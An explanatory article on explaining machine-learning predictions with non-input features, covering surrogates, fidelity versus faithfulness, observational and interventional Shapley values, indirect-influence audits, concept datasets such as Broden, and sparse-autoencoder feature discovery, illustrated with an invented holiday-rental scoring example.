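# Explaining AI predictions with features the model never received

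## What it means to explain a prediction with features the model never received

Explaining a prediction with non-input features means describing what a machine-learning model does in terms of properties it never received. For example, a model that scores photographs may receive only pixels. Someone explaining its scores may still want to report that photographs with a swimming pool tend to score higher. To do that, they need a record of which photographs show a pool, which a second model usually produces, and a simple rule that connects the presence of a pool with the first model's scores.

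The practice belongs to explainable AI, a field that aims to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a given output. Some models need little explanation because anyone with patience can read them, such as a short decision tree or a formula with four terms. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights, so researchers usually explain it *post hoc*, which means they leave the trained model as it is and build an account of it from the outside. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker. Under this definition, an explanation has to be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, and either requirement is easy to meet alone.

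### Pixel 238 and the pool

The most common explanation methods score the importance of each of the model's inputs. This works well enough for a table of loan applications, because inputs such as income and age are also words that people use. It works less well for photographs, where the inputs are pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image has 50,176 pixels, each stored as three numbers. An explanation that gives high importance to pixel 238, the fourteenth pixel of the second row, may be correct and still not help the reader, because that pixel shows sky in one photograph and a ceiling beam in the next. A pool covers a few thousand pixels in one picture and a different few thousand in another, so no fixed set of pixels corresponds to "pool".

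*Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as attractive or not. The researchers first applied SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs, and got importance scores for individual pixels, from which they could learn nothing useful about the face. An explanation in terms of "smiling", "arched eyebrows" and "wearing earrings" was far easier to follow. The same problem arises with text, because language models turn each word into a list of several hundred numbers, and a single number on that list means no more to a reader than a single pixel does.

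Still, the classifier had no input called "smiling". What such an explanation can establish depends on some distinctions that are easier to draw with an example.

### The rental photographs

The following example is invented. A holiday-rental company has 1,000 photographs of its properties and a model that gives each one a score for appeal, from 0 to 100, using the pixels alone. The person who has to explain the scores does not know how the model arrives at them. An outside model goes through the same 1,000 photographs and tags each one for a pool, with 1 for a pool and 0 for none. Scores and tags together make an *extended table*, with one row per photograph. Four of its rows look like this:

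| Photograph | Appeal score, f(x) | Pool tag, z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 74 | 0 |
| 4 | 58 | 1 |

The scoring model f, which is the *explained model*, takes the pixels x of one photograph and returns the score f(x). The outside model h takes the same pixels and returns the *non-input feature* z = h(x), which here is the pool tag. The scoring doesn't use h, so every score would stay the same if the company deleted it.

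The last letter, g, stands for the *surrogate*, a simple model that takes z and approximates f(x). With one column of tags, the simplest surrogate gives one number to every photograph with a pool and another to every photograph without one. SHAP's founding paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), defines the idea most generally, as an "explanation model" that is any interpretable approximation of the original model. A surrogate is fitted to the model's output rather than to the right answer, so a good surrogate for the rental company's model also reproduces its errors. In a worked example in *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree three levels deep learns from the labels that a neural network predicted instead of the original labels in the data.

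*Fidelity* is how closely g reproduces f on data not used to fit g. Guidotti and colleagues measure it with the same scores as ordinary accuracy, but treat the black box's output as the correct answer. In the table above, photographs 1 and 4 both have the tag 1 but score 82 and 58, so no surrogate that uses only the pool column can match both scores.

*Faithfulness*, a different and more important property, is whether an explanation describes what the explained model actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that is wrong about the model. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone able to judge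 would already understand the model and not need the explanation. "Pool" is a very plausible feature because people expect a pool to help sell a villa, and that is a reason to be suspicious of it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible for any simplified account, and they recommend that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

High fidelity does not establish faithfulness. In *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) explained the predictions of networks that classified handwritten digits and film reviews, and added random noise to the readable features that the explanations used. The networks never received those features, so their predictions did not change. The noise should have made the explanations worse, but their measured fit hardly fell. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction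 at a time, matched the networks almost perfectly at every noise level. *GFGE* (2026), a scheme for classifying explanation methods, accordingly treats what a concept means and how well it predicts as claims that need separate evaluation.

A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while a *local explanation* covers one prediction. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classifier that labels faces as male or female. One can ask how much smiling influences the "male" output across all the images, or for one particular image. The answers can differ, just as a pool might be associated with higher scores across the 1,000 rentals but have had no effect on photograph 1's score of 82.

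### Where the labels come from

Two older models often serve as examples of h. One is MobileNet, a family of small image classifiers that Howard, Zhu and colleagues designed at Google for phones and other devices with little computing power (*MobileNets*, 2017). Its standard version takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a benchmark collection of labelled photographs.

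BERT is a text model, also from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having the network fill them in. It outputs a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word and another for the whole passage. It produces a label such as "angry" only after someone adds an output layer and trains it on labelled examples.

Newer models do the same labelling with less preparation. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers without human labels get them from CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase, or from Grounding DINO, which looks for an object named in words. Large language models can label text from a written instruction alone.

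The work closest to this subject, *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), proposes an explainer that learns which features best predict a model's outputs. The explainer can use features from outside the model if it is fitted on a dataset extended to include them. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model whose internals are closed to outsiders, sorted 5,000 pictures into cats and dogs. Rawal and colleagues then ran the pictures through MobileNet, kept its internal numbers for each picture as features, and fitted their explainer on three quarters of the data. On the remaining quarter, its accuracy was 97.6 per cent. But the features were embeddings, lists of numbers without names, so they had to draw the importances back onto the picture as coloured regions to show anything to a reader. Features from an outside model are therefore not always readable. The readable kind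 is a *concept*, a property with a name people understand, such as "striped" or "polite", that can be marked as present or absent.

### The argument of 2016

The idea that an explanation may use different features from the model's goes back, in its current form, to two papers by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME and distinguished the features a model uses from an "interpretable representation" of the same case. For example, a text classifier may use embeddings while its explanation lists which words are present. An image classifier may use three colour values per pixel while its explanation lists which patches of similar pixels are present.

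*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) presents explaining predictions with features the model never received as part of a general case for treating the model as a black box. It argues in part that the best models for images, sound and text rely on features that nobody can interpret. Replacing the network with a simple, transparent model does not help if the simple model uses the same features, because a short formula over several hundred numbers with no clear meaning is still unreadable. An explanation that is separate from the model, however, can use different features, chosen for the reader's benefit.

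Ribeiro and colleagues explained how two classifiers judged the sentiment of the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression that counted single words, and the other was a neural network that worked on sentence embeddings. Both explanations were bar charts of words. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" each had a positive weight, because only the two together made the sentence positive. The shared vocabulary made two very different models comparable, but the neural network's chart looks odd until the reader knows why both weights are positive. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a black box with a separate explanation may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

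They also saw a limit in their own choice of features. Suppose a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Patches of the photograph cannot explain the label, because every patch is sepia and removing one leaves the tone of the rest unchanged. The useful feature would be "sepia-toned", a property of the whole picture that someone or something has to supply.

Supplying it creates a technical problem. LIME alters the readable version of a case and runs the model on the result, so it must convert the readable version back into a real input. It can do this for image patches by greying out a patch, but not for "wearing earrings", since countless different pictures fit that description. Al-Shedivat and colleagues stated the task in nearly the same notation as here, with a model f on inputs x, a separate and more readable set of features z, and an explanation g that should satisfy g(z)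 = f(x). Bitton and colleagues dropped the conversion back to a real input and required only a map from the input to the readable features, which an outside model such as the pool tagger provides.

### Three kinds of feature

Explanations of this type draw on features of three kinds, and much confusion comes from treating them alike.

*Regrouped inputs* are the image patches and groups of words used in 2016. The model being explained receives them in smaller pieces, so they are non-input features only in a weak sense, if at all.

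*Computed descriptions*, such as the pool tag, are features that an outside model derives from the same input. Here z = h(x), so the tag can hold no information about a photograph that was not already in its pixels. The outside model adds general knowledge of what pools look like, learned from other pictures, but two identical photographs always get the same tag. If the pool is behind the photographer, the tag is 0. The tag doesn't show whether the scoring model f uses the pool. The pixels also hold the weather, the furniture and the height of the camera, and f may use any of these or none.

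*Outside facts* come from elsewhere: the date of a photograph, the place, the age of the speaker in a recording. The score depends on x alone, so correcting a wrong date in the company's records would not move a single score. Once the pixels are known, the date adds nothing to a prediction of f(x):

P(f(x) | x, z) = P(f(x) | x).

The scores in the table can still be related to the dates, because some of what the pixels show, such as snow or bare trees, varies with the date. If nothing in the pixels were related to the date, the scores would not be either, except by coincidence in a small sample.

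Guidotti and colleagues recount that in the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that used information from their application forms but not their ethnicity. The program still lowered the chances of applicants from ethnic minorities, because surnames and places of birth indicated ethnicity. An explanation restricted to the program's inputs would have listed surname and place of birth, whereas adding ethnicity to the explanation would have made the discrimination obvious.

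Rawal and colleagues did something similar with a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, that selected candidates for information-technology jobs. The model received only a summary of each résumé. They added the candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the features of the explanation and found that all three had negligible importance. The summaries they print include the candidates' names, which could have linked the model's predictions to race and gender at least.

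A feature's kind depends on the model and on where the value came from, not on its name. Al-Shedivat and colleagues worked with satellite images of Uganda and 65 survey answers about households in the areas pictured, such as their water supply and wall material. For a model that receives only the images, those answers are outside facts. But the network they favoured made its predictions by applying its explanation to the survey answers, so for that network the answers were inputs. Similarly, a speaker's age is an outside fact if it comes from a personnel file, but a computed description if an outside model estimates it from the voice.

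The rental company could likewise fill its pool column from the photographs, using the tagger, or from the listings, where owners tick a box. A bedroom photograph from a villa with a pool would get 0 from the tagger and 1 from the listing.

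## Deciding what the explanation should show

Suppose someone at the rental company writes "the pool raised the score" beside photograph 1, which has a pool and a score of 82. The sentence can mean at least three things:

1. *Association*: photographs with a pool tend to score higher than photographs without one.
2. *Use*: information about the pool reaches the score, because the model computes something from the pixels that goes with pools, and the score depends on it.
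3. *Effect*: photograph 1 would have scored lower without the pool.

People explaining a prediction can easily establish an association and then describe it as an effect. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that methods for measuring a feature's importance often differ more in what they count as relevance than in how they calculate it. So whoever writes the explanation should decide which claim to make before choosing a method.

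### What each claim needs

The extended table is enough to calculate an association without running the model again. If the 300 photographs with a pool average 68 points and the other 700 average 51, the association is 17 points. But a simple comparison can miss a relationship. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two coin flips and an output that is 1 when they differ. Neither coin alone is associated with the output, although together they determine it. Similarly, a model that raised scores for pools in summer photographs and lowered them in winter ones could show no overall association with pools.

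Use is harder to establish. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) discusses a shop that advertises baby products and may be relying on its customers' pregnancies. If the shop gets this information from pharmacy records, it uses it explicitly. If it infers pregnancy from purchases and advertises accordingly, it uses the information through a proxy, and the advertisements are associated with pregnancy. A shop that picks customers by purchases unrelated to pregnancy doesn't use the information, even though the full purchase history would have revealed it. A shop could also advertise to customers it infers are pregnant and hide this by sending the same advertisements to people who are not pregnant and rarely look at its advertising. The advertisements would then no longer be associated with pregnancy, although the shop would still be using the information.

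Datta and colleagues therefore say a program uses a proxy only if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with the protected information and also influences the output. Checking this requires reading the program. Their method does so for linear models, decision trees and random forests, whose intermediate steps can be inspected, but an image network has no such list of steps.

Measuring a feature's effect requires comparing two runs of the model on inputs that differ only in that feature. For a pool, this means editing the photograph, which has its own difficulties. The explanation must also make clear what changed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes an object's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. A feature the model never received also has a label, which can be changed separately. The owner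 could fill in the pool, an editor could paint it out of the photograph, or a clerk could change the label from 1 to 0. Changing the label never affects the score, because the model doesn't receive it. Filling in the pool may also change the garden and the camera angle in the next photograph.

Different readers need different claims. An analyst who wants to describe which photographs score well needs only the association. An owner deciding whether to photograph the pool needs to know the effect, and a developer who suspects that the model has learned "blue" instead of "pool" needs evidence of use. For someone checking for discrimination, the claim needed depends on the standard of fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race, concerns association. Counterfactual fairness, which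 requires predictions to stay the same if the attribute were changed, concerns an effect.

### Shapley values

The dispute over these claims has mostly been about Shapley values, the importance scores that SHAP calculates. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share the proceeds of a joint venture. Let the partners join one at a time and credit each with the amount by which the total rises on their arrival. A partner's credit depends on who is already there, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

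φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of partners, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of partners who arrive before i, and v(S) is what those partners earn without the others.

In an explanation, the partners are features. When every feature is known, v is the prediction f(x), and when none are known, it is the average prediction. The credits add up to the difference between the two. v(S) is harder to define when only some features are known, because the model needs a value for every feature. There are two common ways to fill in the missing values.

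The *observational* version, also known as conditional, averages the predictions for cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The *interventional* version, also known as marginal, keeps the known values and fills in the others from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination makes sense:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Janzing and colleagues give the smallest case in which the two disagree. A model has two inputs and returns the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 is always an exact copy of x1, and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the case x1 = x2 = 1, the values of v are:

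| Known features | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for x2 differs. In the data, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the observational average is 1. The interventional average is 0.5 because it holds x2 at 1 but still draws x1 from the whole dataset.

Each feature's credit is averaged over the two possible orders. In the observational version, whichever feature comes first raises v from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. In the interventional version, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds 0, so their credits are 0.5 and 0. Both versions divide the same total of 0.5, but only the interventional one shows that the model ignores x2.

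### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state this principle as the *Dummy axiom*. A feature is a dummy if changing it never changes f, whatever values the other features have, and a dummy should get zero credit. Shapley values guarantee a similar property for v rather than f, giving zero credit to a feature if adding it to any set S never changes v(S). The observational v depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature that f ignores can still change v, as x2 does.

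They found the same problem in ordinary data when they trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The observational version also gave credit to the other seven. Someone who deliberately kept a feature out of a model and then checked the model this way could wrongly conclude that it was using that feature.

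The axiom gives zero interventional credit to any feature the model never received. If we add the pool tag to the model as an extra argument that it ignores, F(x, z) = f(x), the tag is a dummy by construction, so its credit is zero. It would be zero whether the model scored photographs entirely by their pools or pools made no difference at all, so the result only confirms that the tag is not an input.

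Since f never receives the tag, any credit the tag gets must come from the data or from the outside model h. In the data, the tag tends to occur with pixels that f does use. The model h determines which photographs get a 1, so if it also tags blue awnings, the scores of photographs with awnings affect the credit for "pool".

Fitting a surrogate model g that takes the tags as inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Even interventional Shapley values can then give a tag credit, but that credit describes g, not the original model. Latent SHAP likewise gives credit to features that are not inputs to the model it explains.

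### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose, and that the observational version is not simply a mistake.

Chen and colleagues argue for being true to the model with the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know why this particular model refused and what to change, so advice to change something the model ignores is useless. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its weight times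 its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature is set to the average. The experiment still illustrates why an applicant who can act only through the model's inputs needs to know what those inputs do.

The case for being true to the data comes from biology. A researcher looking for the genes behind a drug response doesn't care which of two correlated genes a particular model uses. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational values, which spread credit across such groups, recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ones.

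They also found that an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. A biologist can switch models like this, but someone who has to explain the rental company's scores cannot, because those scores come from the company's model.

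The observational version has one advantage here, since it can give credit to features the model never received. Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received observational credit and the other features received less. They suggest that the same approach could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its builders excluded, though they concede that a simple analysis of correlations can also find features that stand in for the excluded one.

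Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to both versions. They object to the observational one mainly because the credits depend on which features someone chooses to list. In the two-input example, x1 gets 0.5 when it is alone in the explanation. With one copy beside it, each gets 0.25, and with two copies, each gets a sixth, although the model stays the same. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore report different credits for a sensitive feature because one of them also listed a close correlate. Non-input features make this worse, since there is no natural limit to the list. Adding "blue water" and "sun loungers" to the rental table would take credit away from "pool".

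The calculation is also hard. With d features there are 2^d sets to consider, each with its own conditional average, and few datasets contain enough matching cases to estimate them all. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if one takes the averages directly from the data, and every value in the case to be explained is unique, all the features get equal credit however the model works. This happens because any one of the values is enough to identify the case.

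Kumar and colleagues object that the interventional version runs the model on cases that could not exist. If a third input is always the product of the first two, filling it in separately breaks that relationship, and the model has to extrapolate to data unlike anything in its training. In the two-input example, the interventional average includes the pair x1 = 0, x2 = 1, which never occurs. This does no harm when the model is as simple as f = x1, but a neural network might return anything. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones SHAP generates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

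Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply whichever version one chooses. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same credit, even when one value is far larger than the rest. People also can't tell from a large credit what they should do. In one example, the model has a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets a credit of +2 for it and might try to raise x further, but any change to x would lower the score.

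Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice between the two versions is "not a settled matter" and that they estimate different quantities. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used SHAP method for decision trees, default to the interventional version. *cc-Shapley* (2026) warns that credits computed purely from observational data can reflect spurious associations, which weakens the claim that they capture anything a scientist would want to know.

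Janzing and colleagues seem right that the interventional version is the correct one for explaining a fixed model in terms of its own inputs. But it provides no information about a feature the model never received. The observational version does, but it only shows an association, and the explanation should present it as one.

### Indirect influence

Some questions about non-input features concern *indirect influence*, which differs from both association alone and the effect of changing an input. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used the postcode. In a segregated city the postcode reveals race, much as surnames revealed ethnicity at St George's. Race then influences the decisions only indirectly, through a proxy.

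Their method rests on the idea that one can measure how much information the other columns contain about a feature by trying to predict the feature from them. To measure the influence of race, they change the other columns just enough that nobody could predict race from them. For house value, for example, they work out the distribution within each racial group and then move every group onto one common distribution. A person at the 80th percentile of their own group gets the value at the 80th percentile of the common distribution, so house value still distinguishes between people within a group but no longer between groups. After changing each column this way, they run the original model on the altered table without retraining it and take the fall in accuracy as the indirect influence of race.

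They also propose a variant that suits explanation better, which, like fidelity, treats the model's own original predictions as the correct answers.

In a test with artificial data, column A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was A with a minus sign. A decision tree learned to use only A. An earlier method, which scrambles columns directly, left the tree's accuracy at 100 per cent when applied to B or C, correctly showing that neither had direct influence. With Adler and colleagues' method, accuracy fell to 50 per cent for A and 53 per cent for B and C, because removing the information in B or C also removes it from A. By the same reasoning, x2 in the two-input example would have as much indirect influence as x1. Depending on the method, then, the unused copy gets half the credit, none of it, or as much influence as the original, and each result is a correct answer to a different question.

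Asking which information a model uses, rather than which columns, has a practical advantage because when two columns are nearly interchangeable, the model may rely on one or the other by chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calculates that if a proxy and a harmless feature are closely correlated and similarly important, a SHAP audit of a single trained model flags the proxy about half the time, depending on the random seed.

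The method used by Adler and colleagues has considerable limits. It alters one column at a time, so information that several columns hold only in combination can remain in the data. The method therefore doesn't work for photographs, where no single pixel shows that there is a pool. A large indirect influence also doesn't prove that a model infers anyone's race. Altering the postcode so that it no longer indicates race removes what it indicated about income differences between racial groups, and the model may have relied on that information instead.

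Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to images and to single predictions in *Disentangling Influence*. They trained one network to compress each image into a short code that leaves out a chosen property, and another to rebuild the image from the code and the property together. They could then vary the property, rebuild the image and run the original model on it. They tested this on a model that detected hearts in small pictures of white shapes. The model received only pixels as input, not shape, size, position or orientation. The audit correctly ranked shape first and gave the other properties almost no influence, but it underestimated how much shape mattered. The rebuilt pictures differed enough from the originals to disturb the model's predictions, so the audit was partly measuring the effect of reconstruction errors.

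Language models, like old lending rules, can be indirectly influenced by a feature they never received. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four language models rank simulated patients using fields that can be correlated with a protected attribute withheld from the models. The models relied on these fields even when they carried no useful information, whereas a simple regression fitted to the same examples did not. When the fields became informative, the models' reliance on them grew far less than it should have. Auditing only whether a decision changes would not reveal whether the reliance was justified.

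### When to use the inputs instead

The explanation should use the model's inputs if readers already understand them and want to know what the model does with them or what they themselves could change. Telling someone who was refused a loan "your debts are high compared with your income" is more useful than giving them a label from a second model. Non-input features are worth the extra uncertainty when the inputs mean nothing to the reader, as with pixels, or when the question is about something the model's builders left out, such as race.

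## Choosing the features

The choice of features determines much of the explanation, because a surrogate can give weight only to the features in its table. If the rental company's table has columns for pools and sea views but none for sunshine, no method of fitting will reveal that the scoring model gives higher scores to sunny photographs. The surrogate's weight for "pool" will include some of the effect of sunshine, because people photograph pools on sunny days.

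The features can come from a classifier's existing labels, a dataset people have annotated, an expert, a language model's suggestions, or a search of the data.

### Ready-made labels

The quickest option is to run an existing classifier and use its outputs as the features. MobileNet produces 1,000 values for each photograph in one pass, nobody has to define anything, and the same photograph always gets the same values. Nobody can suspect the company of picking labels to suit the result, because the organisers of an image-recognition competition had fixed them by 2012. But the organisers chose the labels for that competition, and more than a hundred of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's official list are dog breeds. There are classes for pool tables and swimming trunks but none for swimming pools. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so an umbrella in the picture can lower the value for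 "patio" even when the patio is the same.

Annotated datasets offer a wider vocabulary. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five of them into Broden to work out what single units in an image network respond to. Broden has 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Its 1,197 labels range from 11 colours and 47 textures to 584 kinds of object. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel in a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

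Broden's 1,197 labels don't cover everything a network's units respond to. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether the Broden label chosen for a unit described the image patches that activated it most. Among units that people could describe, raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the network's last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human descriptions but only 37 per cent of the labels, because Broden had too few colours and textures to match those units.

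Broden's labels cover only its own pictures, so the rental company can't apply them directly to its photographs. It could train a separate model on Broden's labeled pictures and use that model to tag its own photographs, or it could run the scoring model on Broden's pictures and explain those scores. Researchers have usually used the second approach.

### One model, two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the explanation depends on the images used to produce it. They took an 18-layer network that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, using two parts of Broden: 19,733 images from ADE20k and then 10,103 from Pascal. Their simplest method was a surrogate much like the rental company's. It was a logistic regression that predicted the network's output from the objects people had marked in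 each image, with a penalty that removed most of the objects from the regression. They fitted it on 60 per cent of the images, tuned it on 20 per cent and tested it on the rest.

With the ADE20k image dataset, the main concepts used to explain "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road. "Dog" ranked high for "cornfield" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12 per cent of the pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent in ADE20k.

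Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. Network Dissection gave very different labels to about half of 123 units (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). It labeled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, produced almost unrelated directions for the same concept when the dataset changed. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, even though each direction identified its concept well within its own dataset.

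Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated the most that anyone could learn about the network's behaviour from each dataset. They retrained only the last layer to copy the network's original predictions on that dataset's pictures. This layer could use all the network's internal features, so it should do at least as well as an explanation based on a short list of objects, but it matched only 63.7 per cent of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7 per cent on ADE20k. For a bird classifier tested on pictures similar to its training data, the figure was 89.3 per cent.

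In 2022 researchers had little choice of dataset, because few collections of pictures had object labels. Now the company doesn't need to borrow a dataset, because an outside model can label the photographs that the explained model handles, although it may do worse on photographs unlike those it learned from. The explanation still depends on the pictures used to fit it, however new the network is, so one fitted to seaside villas may not hold once the company starts renting out ski chalets.

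### Concepts that are harder than the answer

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the model recognises beds and uses them to identify the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts were easier to learn than the scenes. They trained linear classifiers to detect each Broden concept from the internal features of an 18-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet, and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. In a dataset of birds, the median was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

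For each of ten scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9 down to "screen door" at 9.6. "Water park" scored 38.3, and one of its concepts, "swimming pool", scored 36.7.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only easily learnable concepts. Their comparison was somewhat unequal, though, because the scene classifier had learned from 1.6 million photographs, while some concepts had barely more than ten examples. The scores also come from a small network that much better ones have since replaced. A current vision-language model would have little trouble recognizing a toilet in a photograph.

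Even a better outside model can tag details that the explained model never learned to detect. Accurate tags are enough to support a claim that a concept is associated with the explained model's predictions, but claiming that the model uses the concept also requires looking for it in the model's own internal features.

### How many features people can use

For the last part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present. The interface used their ticks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

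| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept lists, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the right scene the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect ticking would have produced that result, so every error came from the ticking. Results varied so much between people, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, that the small differences in this column mean little.

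Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing what share of the model's predictions each one got right. Sixteen was the most popular, chosen by 33 per cent, and 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32. Only 6 per cent chose 64. The often-repeated limit of 32 comes from these choices, but it is less firm than it sounds, because nobody tried the task with 64 concepts and accuracy at 32 was no worse than at 16. With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts.

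These findings are about people, so newer models don't make them obsolete. An outside model can tick the features instead of a person, which might make a longer list tolerable, but the reader still has to understand the list. Sixteen features seems a sensible target, and 32 a maximum. These limits apply only to the features the reader sees, so more candidates can be tried first.

### Asking an expert or a language model

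An expert can supply a short list in words that readers already use. A letting agent would probably name pools, sea views, clutter and daylight within a minute. Experts also ask for features that are worth reporting even if they turn out to have little effect. Rawal and colleagues, for example, checked the résumé model for race and gender. A search for predictive features would have dropped both as negligible, and readers would not have learned that either had been checked. However, experts look for features they already suspect, so they can miss others.

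A language model can produce a similar list from a description of the task. Without any of the data, it can draw only on what people generally write about holiday rentals, so its suggestions will be plausible whether or not the scoring model uses them. It does better when given examples. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applies this idea to records of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A language model reads the pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices, and AI annotators then test the principles against the data.

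Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that when an expert or a language model chooses the features, a concept has to be named before anyone can test it. They recommend searching the data when nobody knows which concepts matter.

### Discovering features in text

HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, is a method for such a search. It starts by turning each text into an embedding e, in this case 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then has to rebuild the embedding from a handful of features:

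a = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c))

ê = Va + b

Here a is a list of M feature values and ê is the rebuilt embedding. TopK sets all but the k largest values to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative values. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring ê close to e. For each restaurant review, the network could use at most 32 (k) of the 1,024 (M) features. Since a text deals with few subjects at once, each feature often corresponds to one recognisable subject.

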